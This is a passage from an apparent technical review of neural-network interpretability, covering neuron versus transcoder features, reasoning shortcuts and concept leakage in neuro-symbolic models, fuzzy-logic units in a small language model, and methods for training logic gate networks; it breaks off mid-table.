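Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the weights of 13 open transcoders with those of the original models and found that many learned features closely match a single neuron. These features were a small part of most dictionaries, but in late layers they often accounted for about half or more of all feature activations.

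They also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. In the narrowest pair, with 32,000 features each, about 9,800 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of neurons. With a million features each, the number of matches rose to only 22,000, about half of them near-copies of neurons. The layer has 20,480 units, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A feature that disappears when the starting weights change is a poor candidate for a condition in a rule about the original network.

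Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a block and trained a linear correction for its output. This replacement reproduced the block's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's final predictions closer to those of the original model. A replacement that matches a block's output more closely therefore does not always preserve the model's predictions better.

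Learned features still had an advantage for very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. Yet the neurons had scored 0.988 out of 1 on the standard test of whether a unit's activation separates texts with the phrase from texts without it, so a unit can pass such a test without representing the concept.

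### One job or several

Cammarata's essay makes the strongest claim for single meanings. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He also rejects superposition, the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons. He reports that smaller image networks learn broader neurons instead of mixing unrelated things in one neuron. For example, a smaller network may have one neuron for all cars where a larger one has several for particular kinds.

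Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from growth during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts this as one function with an offshoot, while someone who saw only the activating texts might count two. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. His 90% is best taken as a rough judgement about relatedness. A rule needs more than relatedness, because its condition must specify which of the related inputs make the neuron fire.

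In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata also works, tested the argument more systematically. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%, and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which shows that weak activations matter little for predicting the test text but not what the strong ones mean.

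To study what neurons mean, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's firings into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The method can put very different texts into one mode if the network processes them the same way, so it measures a neuron's role in the computation more than the similarity of its inputs. They say some neurons are still genuinely polysemantic.

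They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text is an easy contrast. A description such as "chemistry" would separate a neuron for acids from most random passages without being precise.
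- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the missing neuron recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it, which is a harder test because the timing and strength have to be right.
- The agents used the descriptions to write new text, some of which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

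How neurons compare with transcoder features depends on the range of activations sampled. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easily an automated judge could distinguish texts that activate one unit from texts that activate others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when only the strongest activations were used, but noticeably worse when samples came from the whole range. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", for instance, it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no dedicated "red" neuron. Mixtures of two to four neurons gave a cleaner signal.

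Other researchers still divide neurons into separate meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that groups the inputs that activate a neuron by meaning, and one of its example neurons responds both to causation and to certain uses of prepositions. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) separate a neuron's meanings using only its weights, without running the model on any text. They rotate the weights to find directions that point strongly to a few words in the vocabulary. Both approaches are consistent with the finding that a neuron's strongest firings usually have one role, but they assume that a single label can leave out part of what a neuron does.

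### More neurons in larger models

The main sparsity figure from Goodfire came from one model. A group posting on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons nevertheless rose:

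| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The Gemma figures are consistent because the largest model needs a little over half the share of neurons that the smallest does but has 36 times as many, so it still needs more neurons in total. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute change for them, and this stricter test may explain part of the increase. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?*, found a similar pattern in neurons that behave alike across independently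 trained models. In larger models, these neurons were more numerous and more selective but made up a smaller share of the total.

In mixture-of-experts models, Goodfire's measurement excluded the "shared expert", a small MLP that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculate that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. Ranking all the active neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same loss.

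The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found expert neurons consistently less polysemantic than those of dense models, especially where the router activates few experts. But a neuron that receives only tokens of one kind has little chance to respond to anything else. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

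In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and proposed tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate their behaviour in unusual situations, which an average over ordinary text can hide. If removing the weak activations raised the loss from 2 to 12 on one token in 10,000 and changed nothing elsewhere, the average loss would rise by only 0.001, or 0.05%, although the model would fail completely on those tokens. The published averages cannot rule out that neurons are harder to read on unusual text, but the objection does not show that they are.

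### Rules over hundreds of neurons

Even if every neuron had one job that a person could name, a rule over neurons would have far too many conditions, though each would be readable. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for the choice between singular and plural verbs, which takes one line to explain in a grammar book. The contributions of these neurons add up, so a reader faces the same problem as with five hundred weighted rules. Goodfire's cut leaves 320 expert neurons in every layer, or thousands per token. It also preserves the strength of each remaining activation, which a rule that recorded only "on" or "off" would lose.

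In Arora and colleagues' largest example, much work remained after the circuit had been found. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their method returned 257 important neurons. If Cammarata's rates for Qwen3-32B applied here, about 18 of these would have two related functions and between five and ten would have no known meaning. The researchers picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations of each group by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, and changing any group except "state" could change its top answer.

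A person could turn these groups into a short rule: if Dallas, then Texas; if Texas and a capital is wanted, then Austin. But this rule leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, so the faithfulness of the full circuit does not apply to it. The group names are also looser than the rule suggests. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for principled ways to group them.

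## What a logic layer leaves unread when linear layers feed it

Building logic into a network from the start is one way to avoid the slow work of sorting hundreds of neurons after training. But a layer of ANDs and NOTs makes the network readable only if people can also interpret the layer's inputs. To understand a unit that computes "A and not B", a person must know what A and B mean. In most hybrid networks, trained linear layers compute both, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that either has a single meaning a person could name.

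Logical rules are easier to check when their operands are named inputs. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), extracted 14 rules from a network that classifies breast tumours and rebuilt them as a logic network. Its conditions compare measurements, such as the mean radius, with fixed thresholds, so a doctor can check each one against a patient's record. A rule about pedestrians in a camera image is harder to check because it depends on what a trained network classifies as a pedestrian.

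### Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose a network looks at two handwritten bits, and a logic layer then computes a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The training labels give only this final answer. Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, point out that the network may read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

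| Bits on the page | Symbols the network passes on | XOR of the bits | XOR of the symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

This network always outputs the correct answer but always misidentifies the symbols. More training data would not help, since the table already covers every case.

Bembenek and Murray call a network "output correct" on an input if the logic layer gives the right answer, and "symbol correct" if the symbols entering the logic layer match the true ones. If the logic is right, symbol correctness guarantees output correctness, but the XOR example shows that the converse fails. So in general, no training method can guarantee symbol correctness from the answers alone, whatever the architecture or amount of data.

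How much we can infer about the symbols from the answers depends on the logic. If the layer added the bits instead, the inverted network would answer 2 for a pair of zeros, and training would correct the inversion.

Bembenek and Murray tested addition with handwritten digits from 0 to 9, using 30,000 pairs labelled only with their sums. They compared three ways of passing the error back through the logic layer, each from 100 random starts. With automatic differentiation, 94 runs reached about 98% accuracy on both the sums and the individual digits. The other six got 48% of the sums right but had a digit accuracy of 0.00. In such runs, the network read some digits slightly too high and others slightly too low, such as a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. If each error is equally likely to go up or down, the two errors cancel half the time, which explains the 48%.

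The second method trained the network towards whichever pair of digits with the right sum was nearest to its current guess. The network learned all ten digits in only 25 of the 100 runs. The third method tried random pairs with the right sum and succeeded every time. But when Bembenek and Murray used it to train a network that already read digits well, and gave it only pairs of identical digits, the network's symbol accuracy averaged 47% and its output accuracy 70%. Poor sums would have warned an engineer of all these failures, but an engineer would get no such warning from the XOR network.

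### Reasoning shortcuts

Failures that do not show in the answers have their own name. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. They also show how to count shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, β the rule, and α a map from true concepts to learned ones. A network that follows α makes no training errors if

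β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The intended map, which leaves every concept as it is, always passes this test. Every other map that passes is a shortcut.

Under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", a scene with neither must map to itself, because it is the only one labelled "go". Each of the other three scenes can map to any of the three labelled "stop", so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps fit the labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts. For the XOR of three bits, each of the eight inputs can map to any of the four with the same answer, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 maps. If the label were 2 × pedestrian + red light, all four scenes would have different labels and there would be no shortcuts.

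Networks do learn these maps. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of model on three-bit XOR, with every possible input in the training set, and collected 30 nearly perfect runs of each kind. All 90 had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the models process each bit separately, none learned one. The same network then handles every bit, so it must either keep all three or invert all three, and inverting three bits changes their XOR. Separate processing doesn't prevent the shortcut with two bits, as Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview, because inverting both leaves the XOR unchanged.

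Gaps in the training data create further shortcuts. If the training data contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can label 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. In a larger version of this test, models in the 2023 study trained on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Performance was measured by F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections. One kind of model scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a model scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts behind them.

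*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind of shortcut, in which a model satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network that never detects a siren satisfies the rule "if there is a siren, stop" in every scene.

A shortcut does no harm if people want only the answers to the original rule, but it matters when somebody reads the explanation or reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and so stops for both. If engineers put it in an ambulance and added a rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, it would drive at pedestrians during emergencies, even though the rule would seem safe to everyone who read it.

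### Attempts to rule shortcuts out

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. In the driving experiment this raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Labels are also expensive, and a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get others wrong.

A second task can help if it uses the same concepts in a different way. Marconato and colleagues trained models on a few digit pairs to predict the sum, the product or both. With sums alone, the concept scores were about 0. With both, they were above 98 for all three kinds of model. This remedy requires a second task that separates the confused concepts, and such a task is easier to find in arithmetic than in traffic.

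Some remedies need no extra labels. Training the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts prevents it from merging two digits into one, but it can still swap 0 and 1 because the swap loses no information. Rewarding the network for using all the concept values evenly does not determine what each value means. In the test with 16 digit pairs, no single remedy was enough for any of the models. Concept labels combined with the evenness reward brought the concept score to 98.6 for one kind of model, 88.0 for another and only 41.5 for the third. The 2025 overview lists ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on the driving data, and none of the four prevented every shortcut.

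Work in 2026 has tried to use less supervision. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled example per concept. If a shared network reads two bits and already treats all zeros alike, one labelled zero would determine which of the two readings is right. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead gives the model a soft preference for concepts that fit known relations. This preference can separate two confused concepts only if the relations distinguish between them.

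Where shortcuts remain, a network can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. The overview describes bears, a method that trains five to ten concept networks and encourages them to find different shortcuts. Their predictions then agree on green lights, which the rule determines, but differ on pedestrians and red lights. A single network often cannot express this uncertainty because it predicts each concept independently. For the bits 1 and 0 in the XOR task, it should give half its probability to (1, 0) and half to (0, 1). If it predicts each bit separately with probability one half, all four pairs get a quarter, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which give the wrong answer.

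A set of rules can be checked for shortcuts before training, but no known method is fast in every case. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether any shortcuts exist is coNP-complete. It also shows that a simple check, which swaps two concept values at a time, is not enough, because a set of rules can pass it and still allow three or more values to change places in a cycle.

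All this assumes that people supply the rules. Many hybrid networks learn their rules, which allows what the overview calls joint reasoning shortcuts. In the XOR task, a network could invert only the first bit and learn "the symbols match" instead of "the symbols differ". Labels for the concepts help, but the network may still learn the wrong rule even when its concepts are accurate. It is unknown whether a stronger remedy exists.

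### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models usually train on concept labels, which removes many shortcuts, but their concepts can still carry information that their names do not suggest. This is called leakage. Suppose a model gives "whiskers" a value of 0.91 for cats and 0.97 for seals. Both values correctly indicate whiskers, but a linear layer can use the difference to tell the animals apart. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that predicts whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

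*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Y is the answer, C the true concept and Ĉ the model's value for it. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed this excess for four designs, averaged over each design's concepts. It was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept by a whole vector, 0.108 for a probabilistic variant, and 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together. Each design was trained only once, so the small gap between the second and third is weak evidence of a real difference.

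The lowest leakage figure, for the energy-based model, is also misleading. The model's concepts leak almost nothing, but they do not explain the answer, because the model predicts it from the image without using them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists energy-based models among the remedies for leakage, but a low leakage score does not show that the answer depends on the concepts, which needs a separate check.

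Leakage tends to raise accuracy, so checking for errors doesn't reveal it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. If that predictor would reach 80% and the model reaches 87%, the extra seven points must come from other information. Correcting such a model's concept values by hand can also make its predictions worse. For example, changing "whiskers" from 0.97 to 1 removes the hidden information that the next layer relied on.

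Another test is to scramble what the concepts mean and see whether the model still works. On a task with ten classes, a model that relies on those meanings should fall to 10% accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used tests of this kind and found strong leakage in an earlier design that gets its concept values from an image-and-text model, but no sign of leakage in the design it proposes.

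*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a remedy called hard concepts, in which every concept is rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding removes the gap between 0.91 and 0.97, but it does not fix the XOR shortcut, where the symbols are already exactly 0 or 1. Other designers add unnamed units beside the named concepts because they think leakage occurs when the named concepts have too little capacity. The 2025 survey counts this as a remedy, while *In Defense of Information Leakage* counts the extra units as another route for leakage. Both descriptions fit, because the named concepts may leak less but the answer then depends on the unnamed units.

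### Votes after the rules

Even a network with readable operands and no parallel path can be hard to follow if many rules contribute to each answer. Alsowail and colleagues' 14 rules classified 89% of tumours correctly. Removing the third rule lowered accuracy to 36%, while removing the fifth, seventh and fourteenth together raised it to 92%. These effects can't be seen in the wording of the rules, so the researchers had to rebuild the network 469 times, once without each single rule, pair and triple. On a diabetes dataset with 31 rules, removing the most important one lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points. By combining such removals with a measure of each rule's average contribution, the researchers cut the tumour rules to four, with 92% accuracy, and the diabetes rules to eight, with 73% accuracy compared with 72% for all 31.

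Their network joins the rules for each class with a fuzzy OR. Using a linear layer instead, as the Rule-based Representation Learner does, makes a network even harder to interpret, because several weak rules can together outweigh a strong one.

### Fuzzy logic in a language model

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a language model in which all three problems can occur. It has 125 million parameters and 12 layers, and a quarter of every MLP block consists of logic units. Two linear layers compute the operands from the running vector x:

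A = σ(W_a x), B = σ(W_b x)

Here σ is the logistic curve, which keeps every operand between 0 and 1. Each pair of operands feeds two units:

A AND B = A × B

A AND NOT B = A × (1 − B)

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the two units output 0.18 and 0.72. The remaining three quarters of the block are ordinary units that use the GELU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU. One linear layer, W_o, then computes weighted sums of all the outputs and adds the result to the running vector. The logic units therefore have linear layers before and after them, and ordinary units beside them. Each block contains 2,304 ordinary units and 768 logic units, and has as many parameters as a standard block with 3,072 ordinary units.

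The logic only slightly worsened the model's perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. After one pass through the training text, its perplexity was 19.11, against 19.00 for a standard model of the same size. A perplexity of 19 means that the model is as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. After a second pass, the figures were 18.36 and 18.32.

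The gap was larger on a test of grammar, and it grew from the first pass to the second. The logic model's accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair rose from 78.8% to 79.0%, while the standard model's rose from 80.7% to 82.3%. Some of the logic model's largest losses were on words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negation nearby, even though the model has a built-in NOT.

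Oskin attributes the loss to capacity. The two outputs of a pair always add up to A, so together they carry only A and A × B. Two ordinary units would give the model two independent features for the same number of parameters.

### How much logic the model used

A unit can have the form of an AND without working as one. If B stays at 0.5 for every input, both outputs equal A/2, and the pair acts as a single ordinary unit. Oskin searched for pairs in which A fires selectively and B is sometimes high and sometimes low when A fires. Fewer than ten of the model's 4,608 pairs met these criteria, and almost all were in the first layer. In 221 of that layer's 257 active pairs, B barely varied when A fired.

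In the clearest case, A fires mostly on very common tokens, such as commas and "the", and B separates these from the content words that also activate A, such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". Most other operands were distributed patterns without a name. The architecture determined how the model combines A and B but not what they mean.

Removing even a single readable unit changed the loss by less than 0.001, because many other units carried the same feature. When Oskin removed the feature itself, by deleting its direction from the layer's output, the damage was 148 times that from deleting a random direction. A person who reads the unit therefore learns about a feature that the model uses, but the model depends very little on that particular unit.

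The amount of logic also depended on the task. During language training, the average of A × B in the first layer fell steadily over the two passes, from 0.195 to 0.087. Oskin interprets this as the layer shifting from logic to ordinary activation, because products of features rarely help predict text. The average is a rough measure of logic, because it also falls if A fires less often.

To test whether another task would have the opposite effect, Oskin trained small networks of the same units on parity, which is XOR over many bits. In 15 runs with seven to nine bits, the share of units doing real two-operand logic rose from under 1% before the network solved the task to 47.5% when it did. A single layer of these units could handle eight bits, compared with six for a single layer of GELU units. The parity and language results use different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable,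 but the parity result is strong evidence that these units can learn logic when the task requires it.

### What happened with more logic

If a quarter of each block can be logic with almost no increase in perplexity, an obvious next step is to replace the rest. Oskin trained the model with increasing shares of logic units, for one pass of about 273,000 steps. A run counted as failed if its perplexity rose above 100 after step 15,000.

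| Share of logic units | Result |
|---|---|
| 25% | Finished |
| 50% | Finished |
| 75% | Failed near step 136,000 |
| 90% | Failed near step 24,000 |
| 95% | Failed near step 32,000 |
| 100% | Failed near step 16,000 |

Each row is a single run. Oskin attributes the reversed order of the 90% and 95% models to chance, and a repeat could change the other steps too. The general pattern is clearer, since all four models with more than half logic failed and the other two finished.

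The 50% model finished with a perplexity of 21.6, which is 2.6 higher than the standard model's. That gap is more than 20 times the gap at 25% and almost four times the standard model's improvement over its entire second pass through the data, though Oskin calls it small.

The failures came with little warning. At step 123,000, the 75% model looked healthy, with a perplexity of about 38. When it failed, its perplexity jumped from 51 to 305 within 250 steps, but the running average that engineers usually watch rose only from 92 to 94.

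Oskin first suspected that the logic block was adding ever larger vectors to the running vector. But fixing the size of the block's output only delayed the fully logical model's failure to about step 19,000, and a linear path beside the logic delayed it to step 69,000. The more likely cause, which Oskin has not confirmed, is that training pushes about half the operands close to 0 or 1. The slope of the logistic curve is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at the midpoint but only about 0.01 when the operand is 0.99. Almost no error signal then gets through, and what does varies sharply. Ordinary units give the signal another path. If this explanation is right, the operands that look most like true logical values are also the hardest to train, a problem that other logic networks share.

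### Units that remember earlier words

The AND and AND-NOT units see only the current position in the text, although attention has already brought in information from earlier ones. Oskin suspected that this explained the grammatical losses, because "nor", for instance, depends on an earlier "neither". A later version of the model therefore adds units that track whether something occurred recently. A linear layer first computes a value M between 0 and 1 for each token, and two units then carry it forward:

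E_t = max(M_t, γ × E_{t−1})

P_t = (1 − λ) × M_t + λ × P_{t−1}

E represents whether an event occurred recently, and P represents how often it occurred recently. The parameters γ and λ, learned in training, control how fast each unit forgets. With γ = 1, E would never forget.

Oskin started γ at about 0.99, so the units initially kept almost all of their value from one token to the next. Training lowered γ, and the median unit of type E then lost half its value in about 1.5 tokens, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.63. If M is 0.95 at "rather", E is about 0.60 at the next token and 0.38 at the one after.

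That is long enough for many grammatical pairs. One unit fires on "rather" and "more" and makes "than" more likely. Others link "made" to "by", "turning" to "into" and "neither" to "nor". A person can state both what makes these units fire and what they add to the output, so they come close to being rules. The best version of the model scored 81.0% on the grammar test after one pass, slightly above the standard model's 80.7%. After the second pass it was still at 81.0%, while the standard model reached 82.3%. These scores also come from single runs.

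The grammar units that Oskin describes as interpretable by construction are only partly so. The construction fixes how they take a maximum and forget, but not what each unit means. Oskin discovered that one unit means "a comparison has begun" by looking at the tokens that activate it, as one would with any neuron, and inspected only four such units by hand. By a rough automatic estimate, a person could name the role of about 2% of the model's parameters, and about 26% of those in the last layer's MLP block. The estimate for MLP blocks is based on the words a unit makes more likely, so it does not test whether anyone can say when the unit fires.

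## What it costs to train a network whose rules can be read off

When a task's inputs already mean something, such as an age or a blood test result, the problem of unnamed operands does not arise, and a network of logic gates can be readable from end to end. Designers who choose such a network usually expect it to be less accurate than an ordinary one. Gradient training needs operations whose output changes smoothly with the weights, but logic gates jump between 0 and 1, so designers train a softened version and round it afterwards. They expect the softened version to train badly when it is deep, and the rounding to reduce accuracy.

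This argument is about how people find the rules. Even if every step is right, there may be accurate rules that gradient training misses.

### Where the slope disappears

A unit that jumps between 0 and 1 gives gradient training no slope to follow. A logistic unit does, but its slope is at most 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the error by one such slope and one weight for every layer it crosses. With weights of 1, at most a thousandth of the error remains after five layers (0.25⁵), and about a millionth after ten. Larger weights can compensate, but only while the units' outputs are near 0.5. With a weight of 4, a unit at 0.5 passes on the whole error, but a unit at 0.95 passes on only 4 × 0.0475 = 0.19 of it, and five such units in a row pass on about 0.0002. The error signal therefore shrinks most when outputs are close to the 0 or 1 of true logic, which probably also caused the failures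 in Oskin's language models.

Soft products can lose the training signal within a single layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, trace the problem to the soft AND of their Rule-based Representation Learner. The slope for one condition's weight includes the product of the factors of all the other conditions. With 100 conditions whose factors are all 0.9, that product is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. When the values are exactly 0 or 1, the slope can be zero. If two conditions of an AND are false, changing either one alone leaves the AND false, so neither gets a signal.

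In a network that learns which of the 16 two-input logic gates each node should use, a node that starts with equal probability on every gate passes no error back to earlier layers. The gates form eight pairs of opposites, such as AND and NOT-AND, and the two outputs in each pair add up to 1, so the node outputs 8/16 = 0.5 whatever its inputs are. Designers usually avoid this by starting each node close to a gate that copies one of its inputs.

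### Training soft gates for a hard network

Suppose a trained node gives AND a probability of 40%, OR 35% and XOR 25%. For the inputs 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and the other two give 1, so the soft node outputs 0.6. Rounding keeps only AND, so the output drops to 0. Many such changes together produce the discretisation gap.

One remedy is to make the gates harder gradually. The network divides its trained scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities. If two gates have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at 0.2. Rounding then changes little, but the probabilities also change about six times less when the scores change, so lowering the temperature too early locks in a poor choice. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes a related method that freezes each layer once its choices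 have settled, so that later layers can adapt to inputs from hard gates.

Straight-through training uses hard gates from the beginning. On the forward pass, each node applies only its chosen gate, so the loss measures the errors of the real logic network. The backward pass uses the slope of the soft version of each node, which is a slightly different function, so the weight updates are only approximately right.

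Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, combined this with random noise on the scores, so that a gate with a probability of 35% is used about 35% of the time. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using 12 layers of about 256,000 gates each. Networks trained with the ordinary soft method could lose 3% accuracy when rounded, and this gap widened with depth. Their method cut the gap by 98% and trained 4.5 times faster. They also show mathematically that the noise penalises sharply curved regions of the loss, where a small change to the weights, such as rounding, can raise the loss a lot.

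### More layers without more accuracy

An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, used straight-through training, so their networks had no discretisation gap. Extra layers still didn't help a standard logic network, in which each gate takes its two inputs from random gates in the layer below. The researchers found that nearly every early gate in such a network affects nearly every output. As a result, the error signals from different outputs fade or cancel.

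Their alternative gives each output its own chain of gates. Each gate combines the result of the gate directly below it with one bit of the original image. With 12,000 gates per layer, the accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

| Layers | Random wiring | Private chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| 150 | 47.9% | 56.5% |

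With the new wiring, adding layers improves accuracy, but going from 50 to 150 layers adds less than half a percentage point. Much wider networks reached 59.6%. Ordinary image networks exceed 95% on these photographs, and in 2024 Petersen and colleagues reached about 86% with logic gates in a convolutional design, which applies the same small circuit across the whole image. The low figures in the table are therefore partly due to the layout of these networks rather than to the use of logic gates.

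The private chains are also easier to read than their depth suggests. In a trained 100-layer network, 88.4% of the gates copied the result from below, and 11.4% combined it with an image bit, so an average chain contains about 11 real operations. But each class has about 1,200 chains voting for it, and each image bit records only whether one colour value of one pixel exceeds a threshold. A person can therefore follow any one chain without learning how the network recognises a frog.

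### Grafting, and a last layer without weights

Wang and colleagues train their Rule-based Representation Learner with a method they call gradient grafting. Every update runs two versions of the network, one with soft weights θ and one with the same weights rounded to 0 or 1. With a step size η, the update is

θ ← θ − η × (slope of the loss at the hard output) × (slope of the soft output with respect to θ)

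Suppose the rule for stopping is an OR in which "pedestrian" has a weight of 0.45. This rounds to 0, so the hard rule leaves out pedestrians and outputs 0 when the right answer is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope at the hard output is −1. The soft output rises one for one with the weight, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.55, which rounds to 1 and adds pedestrians to the hard rule. Straight-through training would instead use the slope of the soft output at the rounded weights, which is often zero for soft ANDs and ORs.

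Wang and colleagues also replaced the long product v in their soft AND with 1/(1 − ln v), which falls towards zero much more slowly. In the example with 100 conditions, this makes the slope nearly 300 times larger. On nine small and four large datasets, their network outperformed the other interpretable methods they tried.

However, it still ends in a linear layer. Perreault and colleagues tested it against their Neural Logic Network at telling from a finished tic-tac-toe board whether X had won. The network with the linear layer spread the answer over many partial rules, while the Neural Logic Network, which has only ANDs and ORs, recovered the exact rules of the game. The Neural Logic Network also uses weights from −1 to 1, with negative weights standing for NOT, and resets its rules during training.

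Tic-tac-toe suits this kind of network because two layers of logic are enough to detect a win, with eight ANDs of three squares each feeding into one OR. Two layers can express any yes-or-no function, but some functions become very long in that form. For example, an AND of ten two-input ORs can become an OR of 1,024 ANDs. A network limited to two layers avoids the worst training problems but loses the shorter descriptions that deeper logic allows for some functions.

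### Help from an ordinary network

An ordinary label tells a logic network only which class is right. A trained teacher also supplies probabilities for the other classes, which gives a more detailed error signal at the output, where backpropagation starts. Suh and Jha mix the two signals in their loss:

α × T² × (divergence from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (cross-entropy with the label)

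Here α sets the teacher's weight in the loss. A higher temperature T makes both sets of probabilities more even, so unlikely classes matter more. The factor T² keeps the teacher's contribution to the gradient from shrinking as T rises.

The accuracies below give every class equal weight. "Best distilled" is the best of four ways of using the teacher.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Logic network | Best distilled |
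|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 68.9% | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| Heart | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% |
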